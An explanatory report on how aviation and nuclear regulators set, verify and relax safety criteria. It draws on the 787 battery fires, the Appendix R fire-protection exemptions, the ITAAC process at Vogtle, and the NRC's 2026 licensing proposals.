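Boeing classified a battery failure that released smoke and fire as catastrophic and one that released smoke without fire as hazardous. It concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and added protection to make overcharging extremely improbable. It also concluded that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, or release hot gas. Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure.

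On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Thermal runaway in one cell had spread to the other seven. Nine days later, a battery failure on an All Nippon Airways flight forced an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. By then the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number of ventings was 52,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about 0.0052² ÷ 2, or one in 74,000. The observed rate, one per 26,000 hours, was nearly 400 times the predicted rate.

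The prediction came from about 14,000 industrial cells made by GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that also made the 787's batteries. None of the industrial cells had failed. The sample may have been large enough. Supporting Boeing's figure with 95% confidence takes about 30 million failure-free battery-hours. For a battery with eight cells, that is 240 million cell-hours, which 14,000 cells would accumulate in about two years. The weakness was that industrial cells do not go through the altitude changes or pattern of use that aircraft batteries do, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of the two.

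The belief that runaway would not spread depended mainly on one test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke and warmed its neighbours, but they did not vent. The test used an early version of the battery, at the temperature of a typical flight rather than the maximum of 158 °F, and the battery's case was not grounded, as it would be on the aircraft. When the NTSB had the test repeated at 158 °F after the Boston fire, runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators tested three batteries, and runaway spread in the two they had grounded, one of them at only 86 °F. They also judged the original testing insufficient, according to FlightGlobal.

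AIN's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013) reported that, a month after the fire, NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman said several assumptions used in applying the nine special conditions had proved incorrect. The final report found that one of the conditions prohibited what happened in Boston, but the FAA had approved a compliance plan with no certification test in which a cell went into runaway. No document linked each condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions, design requirements and tests. Such a document would probably have exposed the gap, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA tell its engineers to look for those links.

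The special condition therefore identified the right danger years in advance but did not specify how Boeing had to prove it had dealt with that danger. This is common with new technology, where the regulator can describe a bad outcome before anyone has a reliable test for it. An industry standard for testing these batteries came out in 2008, after the conditions were final. The committee that wrote it included Boeing, GS Yuasa and Thales, the contractor between them. After the fire, the FAA said it was working to add a test that forces a single cell into thermal runaway.

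Boeing set the 787 battery's maximum operating temperature at 158 °F because it used that figure for the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. The NTSB found that the 787's lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 144 °F.

Regulators grounded the 787 until Boeing had redesigned the battery and put it in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke outside. The special conditions had not required an enclosure that could withstand runaway in the whole battery. Boeing should have assumed this failure from the start, because the guidance it was using called for extra caution where data could not justify a critical assumption. In January 2014 a cell vented on another Japan Airlines 787, at Narita. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) says a technician saw white smoke coming from under the fuselage, where the new duct releases it. The failure did not spread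 to the other cells.

### The fire rule after Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including over 600 that were important to safety. *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how little the rules had required until then. The NRC had generally accepted a plant's fire protection if it met an industry standard and satisfied a major insurer.

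After the fire, NRC staff assessed plants one by one against new guidelines. They agreed with many owners but kept having the same disputes with others. NRC's *Fire Protection Program for Operating Nuclear Power Plants* (1980) blamed general requirements that left room for argument about whether a particular method was good enough. The agency replaced them with a detailed rule, Appendix R, for plants that had been operating before 1979. If two sets of shutdown cables were in the same area, the owner had to protect one of them in any of these ways:

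- a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours
- a one-hour barrier with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment
- 20 feet of separation with nothing combustible in between, plus detectors and automatic equipment

Owners could not easily move cables in a finished plant, so the rule also gave them thirty days to apply for exemptions. Connecticut Light & Power challenged the rule. Judge Mikva (1982) upheld it in *Connecticut Light & Power Co. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, but wrote that the NRC had only barely followed the required procedures. The company complained that the final version was much more rigid than the proposal. Mikva pointed to the exemptions, which gave owners a "fourth alternative" if they could prove that another method worked as well. The NRC's lawyer told the court that, with exemptions, the final rule was functionally the same as the proposal.

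*Court of Appeals Decision on Fire Protection Rule* (Cunningham, 1982), a memo by the NRC's legal director, explained how to apply the ruling. The owner bore the burden of proof, and the safety standard was the same as for other exemptions. But the staff had to keep an open mind, even about fire-retardant coatings, which the NRC had said it did not expect to accept. These exemptions thus served the same purpose as equivalent safety findings, and the NRC planned for them from the start.

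### Nine hundred exemptions

The NRC has issued about 900 exemptions from Appendix R since 1981, according to GAO. Surviving records show that it did not grant every request, but they are too scattered to give an overall refusal rate. At one plant, it granted 15 of 18 requests in 1983, and the owner withdrew another (NRC letter to the plant). In February 1984 the NRC refused to postpone a decision on 16 requests from another owner and denied them all. The same year, a list that Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared for the NRC named 20 reactors whose owners had received denials. These owners had six weeks to appeal, or up to six months to modify the plant or describe how they would provide another means of shutting it down.

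The total also understates how far plants departed from the rule, because one exemption can cover many departures. GAO found a site that relied on 584 "operator manual actions" under 15 exemptions. In a manual action, a worker operates equipment by hand, such as a valve, because fire might disable the cables that control it. Appendix R does not list manual actions among its methods. A few simple ones may be safe, but at one site workers would have to complete more than 20 within 25 minutes during a fire.

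Many plants adopted manual actions in the 1990s, after a common fire wrap called Thermo-Lag failed tests. Some had formal exemptions, while others relied on what they said was verbal approval from NRC staff or copied actions the agency had approved elsewhere. In 2005 the NRC proposed allowing manual actions without an exemption in areas with detectors and automatic fire suppression. It dropped the proposal the next year, partly because owners objected to the cost, and told plants to fix any unapproved actions or apply for exemptions by March 2009. The owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania requested exemptions for 31 manual actions that month and withdrew 14 of the requests a year later as unnecessary.

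The NRC loosened an exemption at Indian Point 3 in New York after the evidence for it failed. According to vLex's *Brodsky v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n*, the agency granted exemptions in 1984 for areas where a wrap called Hemyc protected the cables. Hemyc was thought to withstand fire for an hour, but by 2005 NRC tests had shown that it could not. The public radio station WAMC reported that the agency revised the exemption in September 2007 to accept a barrier rated for 24 minutes.

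Opponents asked for a hearing, and the NRC refused. In *Brodsky v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit rejected most of their objections but ruled that the agency had not properly dealt with public participation in its environmental review. The NRC then took comments and left the exemption in place, and a judge upheld the result, according to Mid-Hudson News' *Judge upholds fire protection exemptions for Indian Point*. The opponents won the right to comment only years after the NRC had made its decision, which was much less useful to them than commenting beforehand.

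### The risk-informed alternative

In 2004 the NRC gave owners another option for fire protection, based on the National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 805. The owner estimates where fires are likely to start and what they would damage, then concentrates protection where the risk is greatest. By May 2008, owners of 46 of the country's 104 reactors had said they would adopt it. The owners GAO interviewed mainly wanted to get rid of exemptions, and one site with two reactors expected to eliminate more than 1,200 manual actions.

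Fire specialists told GAO that the approach could improve safety but had weaknesses. Serious fires at nuclear plants are so rare that there is little data for the risk estimates. An analysis cannot account for a fire nobody thought to include, and mistakes by workers are hard to model. A risk assessment is also harder to inspect than a barrier with a stated rating. Some owners thought the analysis would cost millions of dollars and rely on worst-case assumptions that led to unnecessary changes.

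If a plant switches to this option, it may no longer need its exemptions even though its cable layout is unchanged, because the analysis now justifies that layout. This can be an improvement, since the owner has to consider the plant's fire risks together instead of defending each departure separately. But fewer exemptions alone do not show that plants have become safer.

### When departures weaken a standard

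The NRC had a good reason to grant many of the nine hundred exemptions. It said in 1980 that nobody had yet written requirements that suited every plant's layout. Exemptions let it hold owners to a known standard unless they proved that something else was as good. Otherwise, it would have had to weaken the rule until the old plant with the most awkward layout could comply, or keep arguing with each owner separately.

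In a letter about GAO's recommendations, the NRC (2008) stated that it had checked whether each fire exemption it granted provided equivalent safety. Plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007, and none threatened a safe shutdown. This record gives only limited reassurance about the exemptions, because most of the fires were in areas unimportant to shutdown or happened while the reactor was already off, and so did not test the exempted protection.

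The informal departures weakened the standard more than the formal ones did. Some plants used fire watches, workers who patrol for signs of fire, as a temporary substitute for repairs, and one did so for over five years instead of replacing faulty seals. In 1998 the NRC suspended enforcement over certain short circuits that a fire could cause, because it could not agree with the industry on what the rules required, and the suspension was still in force ten years later. Neither arrangement required the owner to show that the plant was as safe as the rule intended.

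The agency also lost track of what it had approved. It stopped keeping a central count of exemptions in 2001, and inspectors often relied on the plant's own paperwork. One commissioner called the result a "patchwork of requirements". GAO recommended a central database of exemptions, manual actions and long-term temporary measures, and now lists the recommendation as implemented. Each exemption should also record the evidence it depends on, so that the agency knows which exemptions to reopen when a material such as Hemyc fails a test.

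If many applicants request the same departure, the regulator should consider changing the rule. The FAA was slow to do this with its system safety rule, section 25.1309. In April 2003 it announced that manufacturers could use a committee's proposed replacement by requesting an equivalent safety finding, and Boeing followed the accompanying draft guidance on the 787. The FAA did not add a separate limit for hazardous failures to the rule until 2024. For those 21 years, anyone who read only the published regulation could have misunderstood the standard new airliners were meeting.

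## Inspections and tests written into the combined license

Besides approving a plant's design, the NRC has to establish that the company has built what it described and that the plant works. For a plant with a combined license, it relies on the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) listed in that license.

### Building first and arguing afterwards

Under the older two-step process, the construction permit did not list what the finished plant would have to demonstrate. The rules could change during construction, and opponents could raise a wide range of safety issues at the second hearing.

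The NRC issued construction permits for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in 1976. After Three Mile Island, it began to require emergency plans for the area around each plant, and Massachusetts, just across the border, refused to take part in the planning. Workers finished the first reactor in 1986, but the NRC did not grant it a full-power license until March 1990. By then the plant's main owner had gone bankrupt. On Long Island, a similar dispute led the Shoreham plant to close before it had operated commercially.

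The opponents had a serious point about evacuation, and the second hearing gave them a real chance to argue it. But the hearing came when delay cost the owner the most and the NRC would have found it hardest to refuse a license.

Part 52, which the NRC adopted in 1989, moved most of the licensing debate to before construction. Opponents sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act entitled them to raise new safety problems once a plant was complete. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington partly agreed in 1990, but the full court upheld the rule in 1992. Congress then wrote the arrangement into the Atomic Energy Act through the Energy Policy Act of October 1992. The license must now contain the tests and criteria "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, according to the license, the Atomic Energy Act and the regulations.

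### One test from start to finish

The two reactors that Southern Nuclear built at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are AP1000s, a Westinghouse design. Each has accumulators, tanks of borated water under gas pressure that empty into the reactor if a pipe breaks and the reactor's pressure falls. One of the ITAAC entries in the original license concerned these tanks. In paraphrase, it read:

| Design commitment | Inspection, test or analysis | Acceptance criterion |
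|---|---|---|
| The passive core cooling system supplies water, boron and safety injection to the reactor during design basis accidents. | Partly fill each accumulator with water, pressurize it with nitrogen, open the valves and let the water flow towards the reactor. Calculate the line's resistance to flow from the results. | The calculated resistance between each accumulator and the reactor vessel is within a stated range. |

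The range has an upper limit because too much resistance makes the water arrive too slowly, and a lower limit because too little may let the tank run out too soon.

After the test, Southern has to send the NRC a closure notice that explains what it did and why the result passes. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, which sets out the reasons for letting Vogtle 3 operate, the staff reviewed every notice. They checked that each one repeated the license entry word for word, that Southern had done every kind of activity the entry required, and that the method was sound and repeatable. A notice would fail if it reported an accumulator flow test but no calculation, or if it only stated that the result met the criterion.

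A reviewer cannot tell from a notice whether the test took place as described, so inspectors check a sample of the work. The NRC selected about 37% of Vogtle 3's entries for inspection, choosing those where an inspection would give the most assurance against a significant construction flaw. Inspectors also compared some notices with the records behind them. These checks could overturn a notice. According to the NRC's final *Key for Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC) Status Report*, Southern reported one security entry complete in late 2020, but the notice contained too little information. This led to an inspection finding, and Southern had to submit another notice in 2021.

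Construction continues around finished work, so a valid test result can go out of date. The company must send a post-closure notice if any of the following applies:

- The original notice contained a material error or omission.
- The company will check repaired or altered equipment by a significantly different method.
- An engineering change materially alters the basis for concluding that the equipment passed.
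- The entry now covers additional items that need checking.
- Some other activity materially alters that basis.

If Southern replaced an accumulator valve and repeated the same flow test, it would not normally have to notify the NRC again, but it probably would if it relied on a calculation instead of a second test. The NRC can also act on its own information. In *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc.; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2022), a notice accepting a batch of completed entries, the agency warned that its staff could reopen any of them before the final decision.

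Once every entry is closed, the company notifies the NRC. The agency then decides whether to make the finding required by 10 CFR 52.103(g), that all the acceptance criteria are met. For Vogtle 3, the NRC's *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022) is two sentences long. After the finding, the entries generally stop being requirements, and the operating limits in the license take effect.

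### Who can still ask for a hearing

The 1992 law gives the public a narrow opportunity to challenge the finished plant. A petitioner must make an initial showing that the company has missed or will miss a criterion, identify the specific consequences for operation, and show that they would undermine reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Even if the Commission grants a hearing, it can let the plant run in the meantime if it concludes that the public will be adequately protected during that period.

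Someone who thinks a criterion is too weak cannot challenge it in this hearing and must separately ask the NRC to change the license. The agency has much more discretion over such requests.

The timing is also awkward, because much of the testing may be unfinished when the NRC announces the opportunity to request a hearing. The company therefore has to explain, 225 days before the scheduled fuel loading, how it will complete each unfinished entry. Petitioners can challenge these plans, but they have to predict failures that haven't happened yet. The NRC published its announcement for Vogtle 3 in early 2020, more than a year before it sent a team to investigate serious problems with the plant's electrical cables. Petitioners could still have filed late based on new information, but they would have had to show good cause.

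### Parts of the design left for later

The argument for a narrow final hearing, that opponents have already had their chance to examine the design, is less convincing when the design is incomplete. In a few areas, the NRC has certified designs using design acceptance criteria, which specify the process and limits that a later, detailed design must satisfy. The company completes the design after certification, often after it has its license, and shows through ITAAC that the finished design meets the criteria.

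The reasons for this were practical. A designer cannot calculate the final stresses in a pipe without knowing its exact route and the equipment it connects to, which the buyer may not have chosen yet. A digital control system designed in full at certification could be obsolete by the time anyone built the plant. For Vogtle, the NRC prepared special inspection procedures for design acceptance criteria on safety-related piping, the effects of pipe ruptures, and digital controls and software. It initially decided to inspect every such entry.

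Postponing these decisions brought back part of the problem that Part 52 was meant to solve. The NRC had to judge engineering work after construction had begun, and outsiders could not examine that work when it issued the license. The arrangement is easier to defend for piping, where engineers use established methods and can compare calculated stresses with fixed limits. It is harder to defend for software, because a good development process can still produce a faulty program.

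### Ten years at Vogtle

Vogtle 3 received its combined license on 10 February 2012 with 875 ITAAC. Of these, 819 came from the certified AP1000 design and 56 were specific to the site. The total had fallen to 398 by 29 July 2022, when Southern reported them all complete.

In the presentation *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Roberts, Southern's ITAAC manager, counted 215 licensing actions for Vogtle 3 and 4 over the same period. These were amendments, exemptions and approvals to depart from engineering codes, about one every two and a half weeks. By mid-2022, NRC inspectors had spent 143,000 hours on the two reactors, including preparation, travel and writing reports, or about 70 years of full-time work.

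The NRC made its finding for Vogtle 3 on 3 August 2022, five days after Southern's final notice. For Vogtle 4 it took eight days in July 2023. Neither reactor went through the kind of long dispute that had held up Seabrook after it was built. Part 52 protects a company from a late dispute over the criteria, but not from the difficulty of building a new design. Vogtle 3 entered commercial operation about seven years late, after Westinghouse went bankrupt and the project changed its lead contractors. Two similar reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina were licensed a few weeks after Vogtle, and their owner abandoned them in 2017.

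Most of the reduction in the number of ITAAC was a change in bookkeeping. Southern found it burdensome to approve and submit hundreds of notices, so it asked to combine related entries and delete those that another entry already covered. For example, the NRC merged entry 586 into entry 622. The agency expected a combined entry to take as long to review as its parts, but early discussion of Southern's plans made the reviews faster. The disadvantage was that Southern could not close a large entry until all the work was done, even if it had finished most of it years before.

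Other amendments changed the substance of an entry without changing the total. In 2016 Southern closed two entries on fire protection. License Amendment 58 then revised their acceptance criteria, and in 2017 Southern had to notify the NRC again that the plant met them. The accumulator test also changed. The license specified nitrogen, but the plant's nitrogen system was not ready, so Southern wanted to use compressed air. Although air was technically acceptable, Southern needed both an amendment and an exemption to use it. Readers can learn almost nothing about whether the standard changed from the fall from 875 to 398 entries, so they have to compare the wording of the entries that remain.

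### The cables

A reactor has separate sets of safety cables so that one fire or electrical fault cannot disable all of them. This works only if installers keep the sets apart from each other and from ordinary cables. In 2021 the NRC sent a team to Vogtle 3 to find the cause and extent of problems with the electrical installation.

The team found that Southern had failed to identify and correct poor cable separation promptly and had been slow to deal with widespread defects in the supports that hold electrical equipment in place during an earthquake. It also found that installers had not kept the required one inch between safety cables and other cables inside some switchgear cabinets. The NRC classed both findings as White, the second-lowest of its four grades of significance. Southern attributed the problems mainly to project leaders who had not fully applied the quality requirements. Inspectors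 accepted its corrective actions in March 2022.

The NRC recorded 121 findings during the construction of Vogtle 3. It tied 64 of them to particular ITAAC and gave all 64 the lowest grade, Green. The other 57 concerned the construction work more generally. They included the two most serious findings, graded White, even though the license also contained entries on cable separation.

A company might fix every cable error it knows about and pass its tests, while the weak supervision that caused those errors keeps causing others that no test covers. This is a good reason to inspect how a company works as well as check whether it passes.

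### Criteria that were hard to verify

An acceptance criterion in a license is a legal requirement, so the company has to meet it exactly as written. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), the NRC's review of the Vogtle and Summer projects, gives several examples of wording that caused trouble.

Some entries were too vague. Various tests had to take place under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, but neither the license nor the safety analysis report gave values for them. One test involved opening and closing valves that release the reactor's pressure in an accident. Doing this at full operating conditions would have discharged high-pressure coolant into the containment and put the plant through a significant shock. In another case, Southern thought an entry on controlling access to the site required it only to inspect the layout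 of the barriers. The NRC thought Southern also had to show that the equipment worked, and Southern eventually did the tests.

Other entries were too specific or too broad. The coatings inside the containment had to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot, because heavy flakes of paint are less likely to drift into the cooling system's screens. One batch measured 99.88, and Southern had to prepare a report justifying it. A general reference to an engineering code for piping meant that weld spatter, often a cosmetic defect, could delay an entry intended to confirm that the pipes would hold pressure. The NRC responded by creating a category of minor findings.

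One entry was impossible to meet because it required inspecting the protective sheaths on certain temperature sensors "as built", meaning in their final position. Workers cannot install these sensors until the fuel is in the core, and Southern could not load fuel until it had met every criterion. The NRC removed the words "as built" after a 46-day expedited review.

Nist and Lopez-Santiago suggest adding a tolerance to numerical criteria such as the one for coatings. That would help with measurement error, but otherwise it only moves the limit. If 99.5 is acceptable, it becomes the real criterion, and a batch will eventually come in at 99.4. It would be better to work out what density safety requires before setting the limit. The same applies to the nitrogen requirement, which was unnecessary.

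### What the NRC would do differently

The review recommends that the agency and the company rehearse difficult entries together before the work begins, so that they find disagreements over wording early. Southern had sent in its plans for many unfinished entries well ahead of the deadline, and the NRC agreed to review them although no rule required it to. Checking the plans early caught many misunderstandings but missed those where the plan was vague, including the dispute over access control.

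Nist and Lopez-Santiago also want future inspectors to choose their samples more freely. At Vogtle, the NRC selected entries in advance and then wasted time tracking them as the construction schedule slipped. A fixed selection stops inspectors from choosing whatever is convenient, but the NRC had published the list, so Southern knew which entries inspectors planned to examine. A sample chosen during construction would be harder to anticipate, though it would still need to cover every important kind of work.

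Southern and the industry's trade association wanted fewer entries. Roberts argued that an entry that merely repeats a regulation adds no assurance. The NRC agreed to avoid redundant tests but rejected Roberts's argument, because the law requires ITAAC to show, among other things, that the plant complies with the regulations. In 2016 the NRC published a standard set of entries for future water-cooled designs, with more emphasis on how equipment performs. Vogtle's license had been issued four years earlier, so Southern would have needed further amendments to adopt them.

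The review concludes that the NRC protected safety, did not delay construction unnecessarily and generally kept within its planned resources. The short wait between the last notice and the final finding supports the conclusion about delay. However, the agency was assessing its own work, and that wait does not include the time Southern spent preparing about 200 requests for changes.

### Tiers of certified information

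Many of those requests arose from the way the NRC certifies a standard design. It divides the design information into tiers, which determine who may change what:

| Tier | Contents | Current rule for a company that wants to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The main design descriptions, the ITAAC and certain site and interface requirements | It needs an exemption, and also a license amendment if the change affects the license, as any change to ITAAC does. |
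| Tier 2 | The more detailed description of the design | It may go ahead without approval if the change passes a set of screening questions about safety. |
| Tier 2* | Details within Tier 2 that the NRC singled out for control | It normally needs a license amendment. |

The aim was to keep plants of the same design alike, so owners could share training, maintenance and experience, while letting each owner change minor details. But the AP1000 certification put too much in the controlled tiers. The NRC had placed one entire document in Tier 2*, so Southern needed an amendment to edit that document's bibliography. By August 2023, the agency had approved 195 amendment requests for the two reactors, 104 of which included an exemption from Tier 1. In 2018, the NRC let Southern use the Tier 2 process for most Tier 2* information, with nine extra questions to catch important changes.

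The NRC's July 2026 proposal would loosen these controls for everyone. In future certifications, Tier 1 would contain only the ITAAC and descriptions of the plant's features and their functions, without unnecessary detail. A company building an existing certified design could depart from a Tier 1 design description without approval if the change passed screening questions like those for Tier 2. Changing an ITAAC would still require a license amendment but no longer an exemption. Once a plant first reached full power, changes to all three tiers would follow the Tier 2 process.

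Dropping the second application for the same ITAAC change would do little harm, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would still review the change. Letting companies screen their own Tier 1 changes makes the screening questions more important, and the existing questions cover severe accidents only after molten fuel has left the reactor vessel. The NRC acknowledges that, in the worst case, an owner could permanently disable a feature meant to deal with other severe accidents without first asking the NRC. The proposal would extend the questions to all severe accidents.

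The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants to stop considering standardization when it decides whether to allow a departure. It must now decide whether the special circumstances behind an exemption outweigh any loss of safety from making one plant less like the others. The agency says it never rejected a request from Vogtle solely because of this test, and that the analysis was a burden with little benefit.

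That is good evidence that the test did little at Vogtle, but Vogtle was an easy case. One company was building two reactors side by side, and no other American plant of the same design remained for them to diverge from. Standardization matters more when several owners build the same reactor and can learn from faults at each other's plants. The test was also badly suited to its purpose because it considered each change separately. A single change rarely makes a plant less safe merely by making it different, but a hundred changes might leave its owner unable to rely on experience at other plants. The NRC expects the differences to remain modest. It could check this by periodically comparing the plants that share a certified design, and would learn more from that than it did from the existing test.

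## Changing a criterion after it has been set

A regulator may learn that a criterion is too weak while plants that met it are still running. The NRC can tighten the criterion fairly freely for future applicants, but its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits what it can demand of plants it has already approved. Owners who want a looser criterion have usually had to apply for an exemption or a license amendment. In 2026 the agency proposed to let them suggest their own criteria.

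### The backfit rule

A backfit is a new or changed requirement for a plant or design that already has approval. It may come from a new regulation or from a new staff interpretation of an old one. The NRC must show that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in the overall protection of the public and that this increase justifies the cost.

In 1988, for example, the NRC required plants to be able to cope with a station blackout. It estimated that the rule would spare the public 145,000 person-rem of radiation (the doses of everyone exposed, added together) and cost about $60 million. The agency valued each person-rem at $1,000 at the time, so the benefit came to $145 million.

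The cost test does not apply if a change brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements, is necessary for adequate protection, or redefines what level of protection is adequate. The 1985 version of the rule left unclear whether the NRC could weigh cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington threw the rule out in 1987. It held that the Atomic Energy Act forbids the agency to consider cost when setting the level of adequate protection, but allows it to consider cost when requiring more than that. The NRC rewrote the rule to match in 1988, and the court upheld it in 1989.

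Because adequate protection has no general definition, the commissioners have considerable freedom to choose which test applies. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, they ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling. They treated this as necessary for adequate protection, so they did not have to justify the cost. The staff also recommended filters for the containment vents of 31 reactors, but the calculated benefits did not cover the cost, and the Commission never required them. Improvements that guard against very rare accidents often fail the cost test because the harm they would prevent, however severe, is multiplied by a tiny probability.

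The rule also protects owners when the staff change their minds. In 2015 NRC staff told Exelon that its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois did not comply with the regulations on certain pressure-relief valves, although the agency had accepted the company's approach in 2001 and 2004. The staff called this a compliance issue, which needed no cost analysis. Exelon appealed, and the NRC's executive director sided with the company in 2016 because the staff were applying a new interpretation of the rules.

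### How the FAA changes aircraft already in service

The FAA can correct a fault in aircraft already in service by issuing an airworthiness directive, a binding order to owners and operators. Under 14 CFR Part 39, it must first find an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Part 39 does not require the FAA to justify the directive's cost, though the agency normally publishes an estimate of what owners will pay.

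The FAA can issue a directive within days, as it did for the 737 MAX on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash. It required operators to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with repeated nose-down trim, but did not require any change to MCAS. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed in March. The FAA had the power to ground the fleet at any time, but it misjudged how urgent the problem was.

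A directive deals with a fault in a particular design. To raise the standard for existing aircraft in general, the FAA has to write a retroactive rule and weigh its costs and benefits, as it does for other major rules. In July 1996 fuel vapour exploded in the centre tank of TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people aboard. It was July 2008 before the FAA required airlines to fit existing airliners with equipment to make such tanks less flammable.

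Both agencies therefore distinguish between correcting a danger, which must be done whatever it costs, and making an improvement, which must be worth the money. The FAA can tell them apart more easily because thousands of similar aircraft produce failure reports steadily. The NRC regulates only about a hundred reactors, many of them different from one another, so it has to rely more on calculations.

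### Measuring a change by its risk

The most important of these calculations is the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that an accident will badly damage a reactor's fuel. Engineers calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the likelihood of each initial fault with the chances that the equipment and operators will fail to deal with it. A related measure, large early release frequency, covers accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby could leave.

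Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) traces the NRC's move towards measured performance to the mid-1990s, when the industry complained about prescriptive standards and Congress demanded more objective criteria. In 1998 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how to use risk estimates to support a change to a plant's license. The NRC will normally consider a change that increases core damage frequency by less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. It may accept an increase of up to 10⁻⁵ if the plant's total stays below 10⁻⁴, but does not normally accept larger increases. The owner must also preserve safety margins and defense in depth, which is the use of several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to a radioactive release.

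Suppose an owner wants to replace a backup pump with a less reliable model, which would raise the plant's core damage frequency from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.04 × 10⁻⁵. The increase of 4 × 10⁻⁷ is well within the lowest band. In effect, the guide lets owners make changes that add a limited amount of risk, whereas the older rules required them to keep listed equipment.

Part 53, the licensing route that took effect in April 2026, lets applicants for new reactors shape more of the criteria from the start. It grew out of a 2019 law that, according to NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors Proposed Rule*, gave the agency until the end of 2027 to write an optional framework for any reactor technology. Under the final rule, the developer defines what each safety feature has to achieve in an accident, then shows that the feature can do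 it through some combination of analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience. A company with a molten-salt reactor, for example, no longer has to explain why a limit for zirconium cladding does not apply.

### The July 2026 proposal

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months. The order called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for deciding which accidents matter, and for strict limits on when the agency may demand design changes during construction. The NRC's largest response, a proposal of more than 550 pages, came in July 2026. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) sorts it into 17 provisions. Besides the changes to the emergency cooling rule, General Design Criterion 28 and certified designs, the proposal would extend license renewals from 20 to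 40 years and let companies start building some parts of a plant once the NRC has accepted their application for review.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or $802 million if future savings are discounted at 7% a year. Its other main argument is that exemptions are a poor way to regulate. Mike Franovich, a senior NRC official, told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that staff and applicants spend a lot of time debating whether a design needs an exemption (transcript in NRC, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 2026).

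### Criteria proposed by the applicant

New sections 50.220 and 52.220 would let an applicant or an existing owner propose an alternative to an acceptance criterion in the regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained at a public meeting in August that an alternative would be easier to request than an exemption, because the applicant or owner would not need to show special circumstances. But it would be harder to get on safety grounds, because it would have to provide the same level of safety as the original criterion, while an exemption requires only that there be no undue risk. The new sections would cover only acceptance criteria, while an exemption can excuse an owner from any part of a regulation.

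In the earlier example of cables in a bare concrete room, the owner could propose a limit on combustible material and a maximum calculated cable temperature in place of the three-hour fire barrier. The owner would have to show that these limits protected the cables as well as the barrier would.

Under draft guide DG-1464, the company's application should state which conditions the new criterion addresses and give a number or a performance target. The panel that evaluates the alternative has to consider safety margins and defense in depth. The company should also assess the combined effect of all its alternatives, because ten alternatives that each look harmless might all rely on the same backup pump.

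The new sections would give the NRC something close to the FAA's equivalent level of safety finding. This would improve on the exemption process, where the special circumstances test is mostly about why an owner wants to depart from a rule. Those reasons are little evidence of whether the plant will be safe. However, "the same level of safety" is hard to check when the old criterion is a temperature and the new one is a probability, so much will depend on how skeptical the reviewers are.

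### Sorting accidents by frequency

Under draft guide DG-1454, the frequency of an initiating event (the fault that starts an accident) would determine how the applicant must analyse that event. To allow for uncertainty, the applicant would use the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency rather than the best estimate.

| Upper bound, per reactor-year | Category | Required analysis |
|---|---|---|
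| 10⁻⁴ or more | Design basis event | Traditional conservative methods, to show that safety-related equipment can cope |
| From 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁴ | Beyond design basis event | Realistic assumptions, with an evaluation of the main uncertainties |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

Suppose the developer of a sodium-cooled reactor estimates that a large coolant leak will occur 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per reactor-year, with an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The leak is a design basis event, so the developer has to analyse it with pessimistic assumptions and rely on equipment built to the strictest standards.

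After the developer does more tests on the pipes, the upper bound falls to 8 × 10⁻⁵. The leak is now a beyond design basis event, even though the best estimate has not changed. The developer can use realistic assumptions and count on ordinary equipment that the leak would not disable. It still has to show adequate margins and defense in depth, and check for "cliff-edge" effects, where slightly worse conditions would lead to a much worse accident. If the bound fell below 10⁻⁶, the developer could normally leave the leak out.

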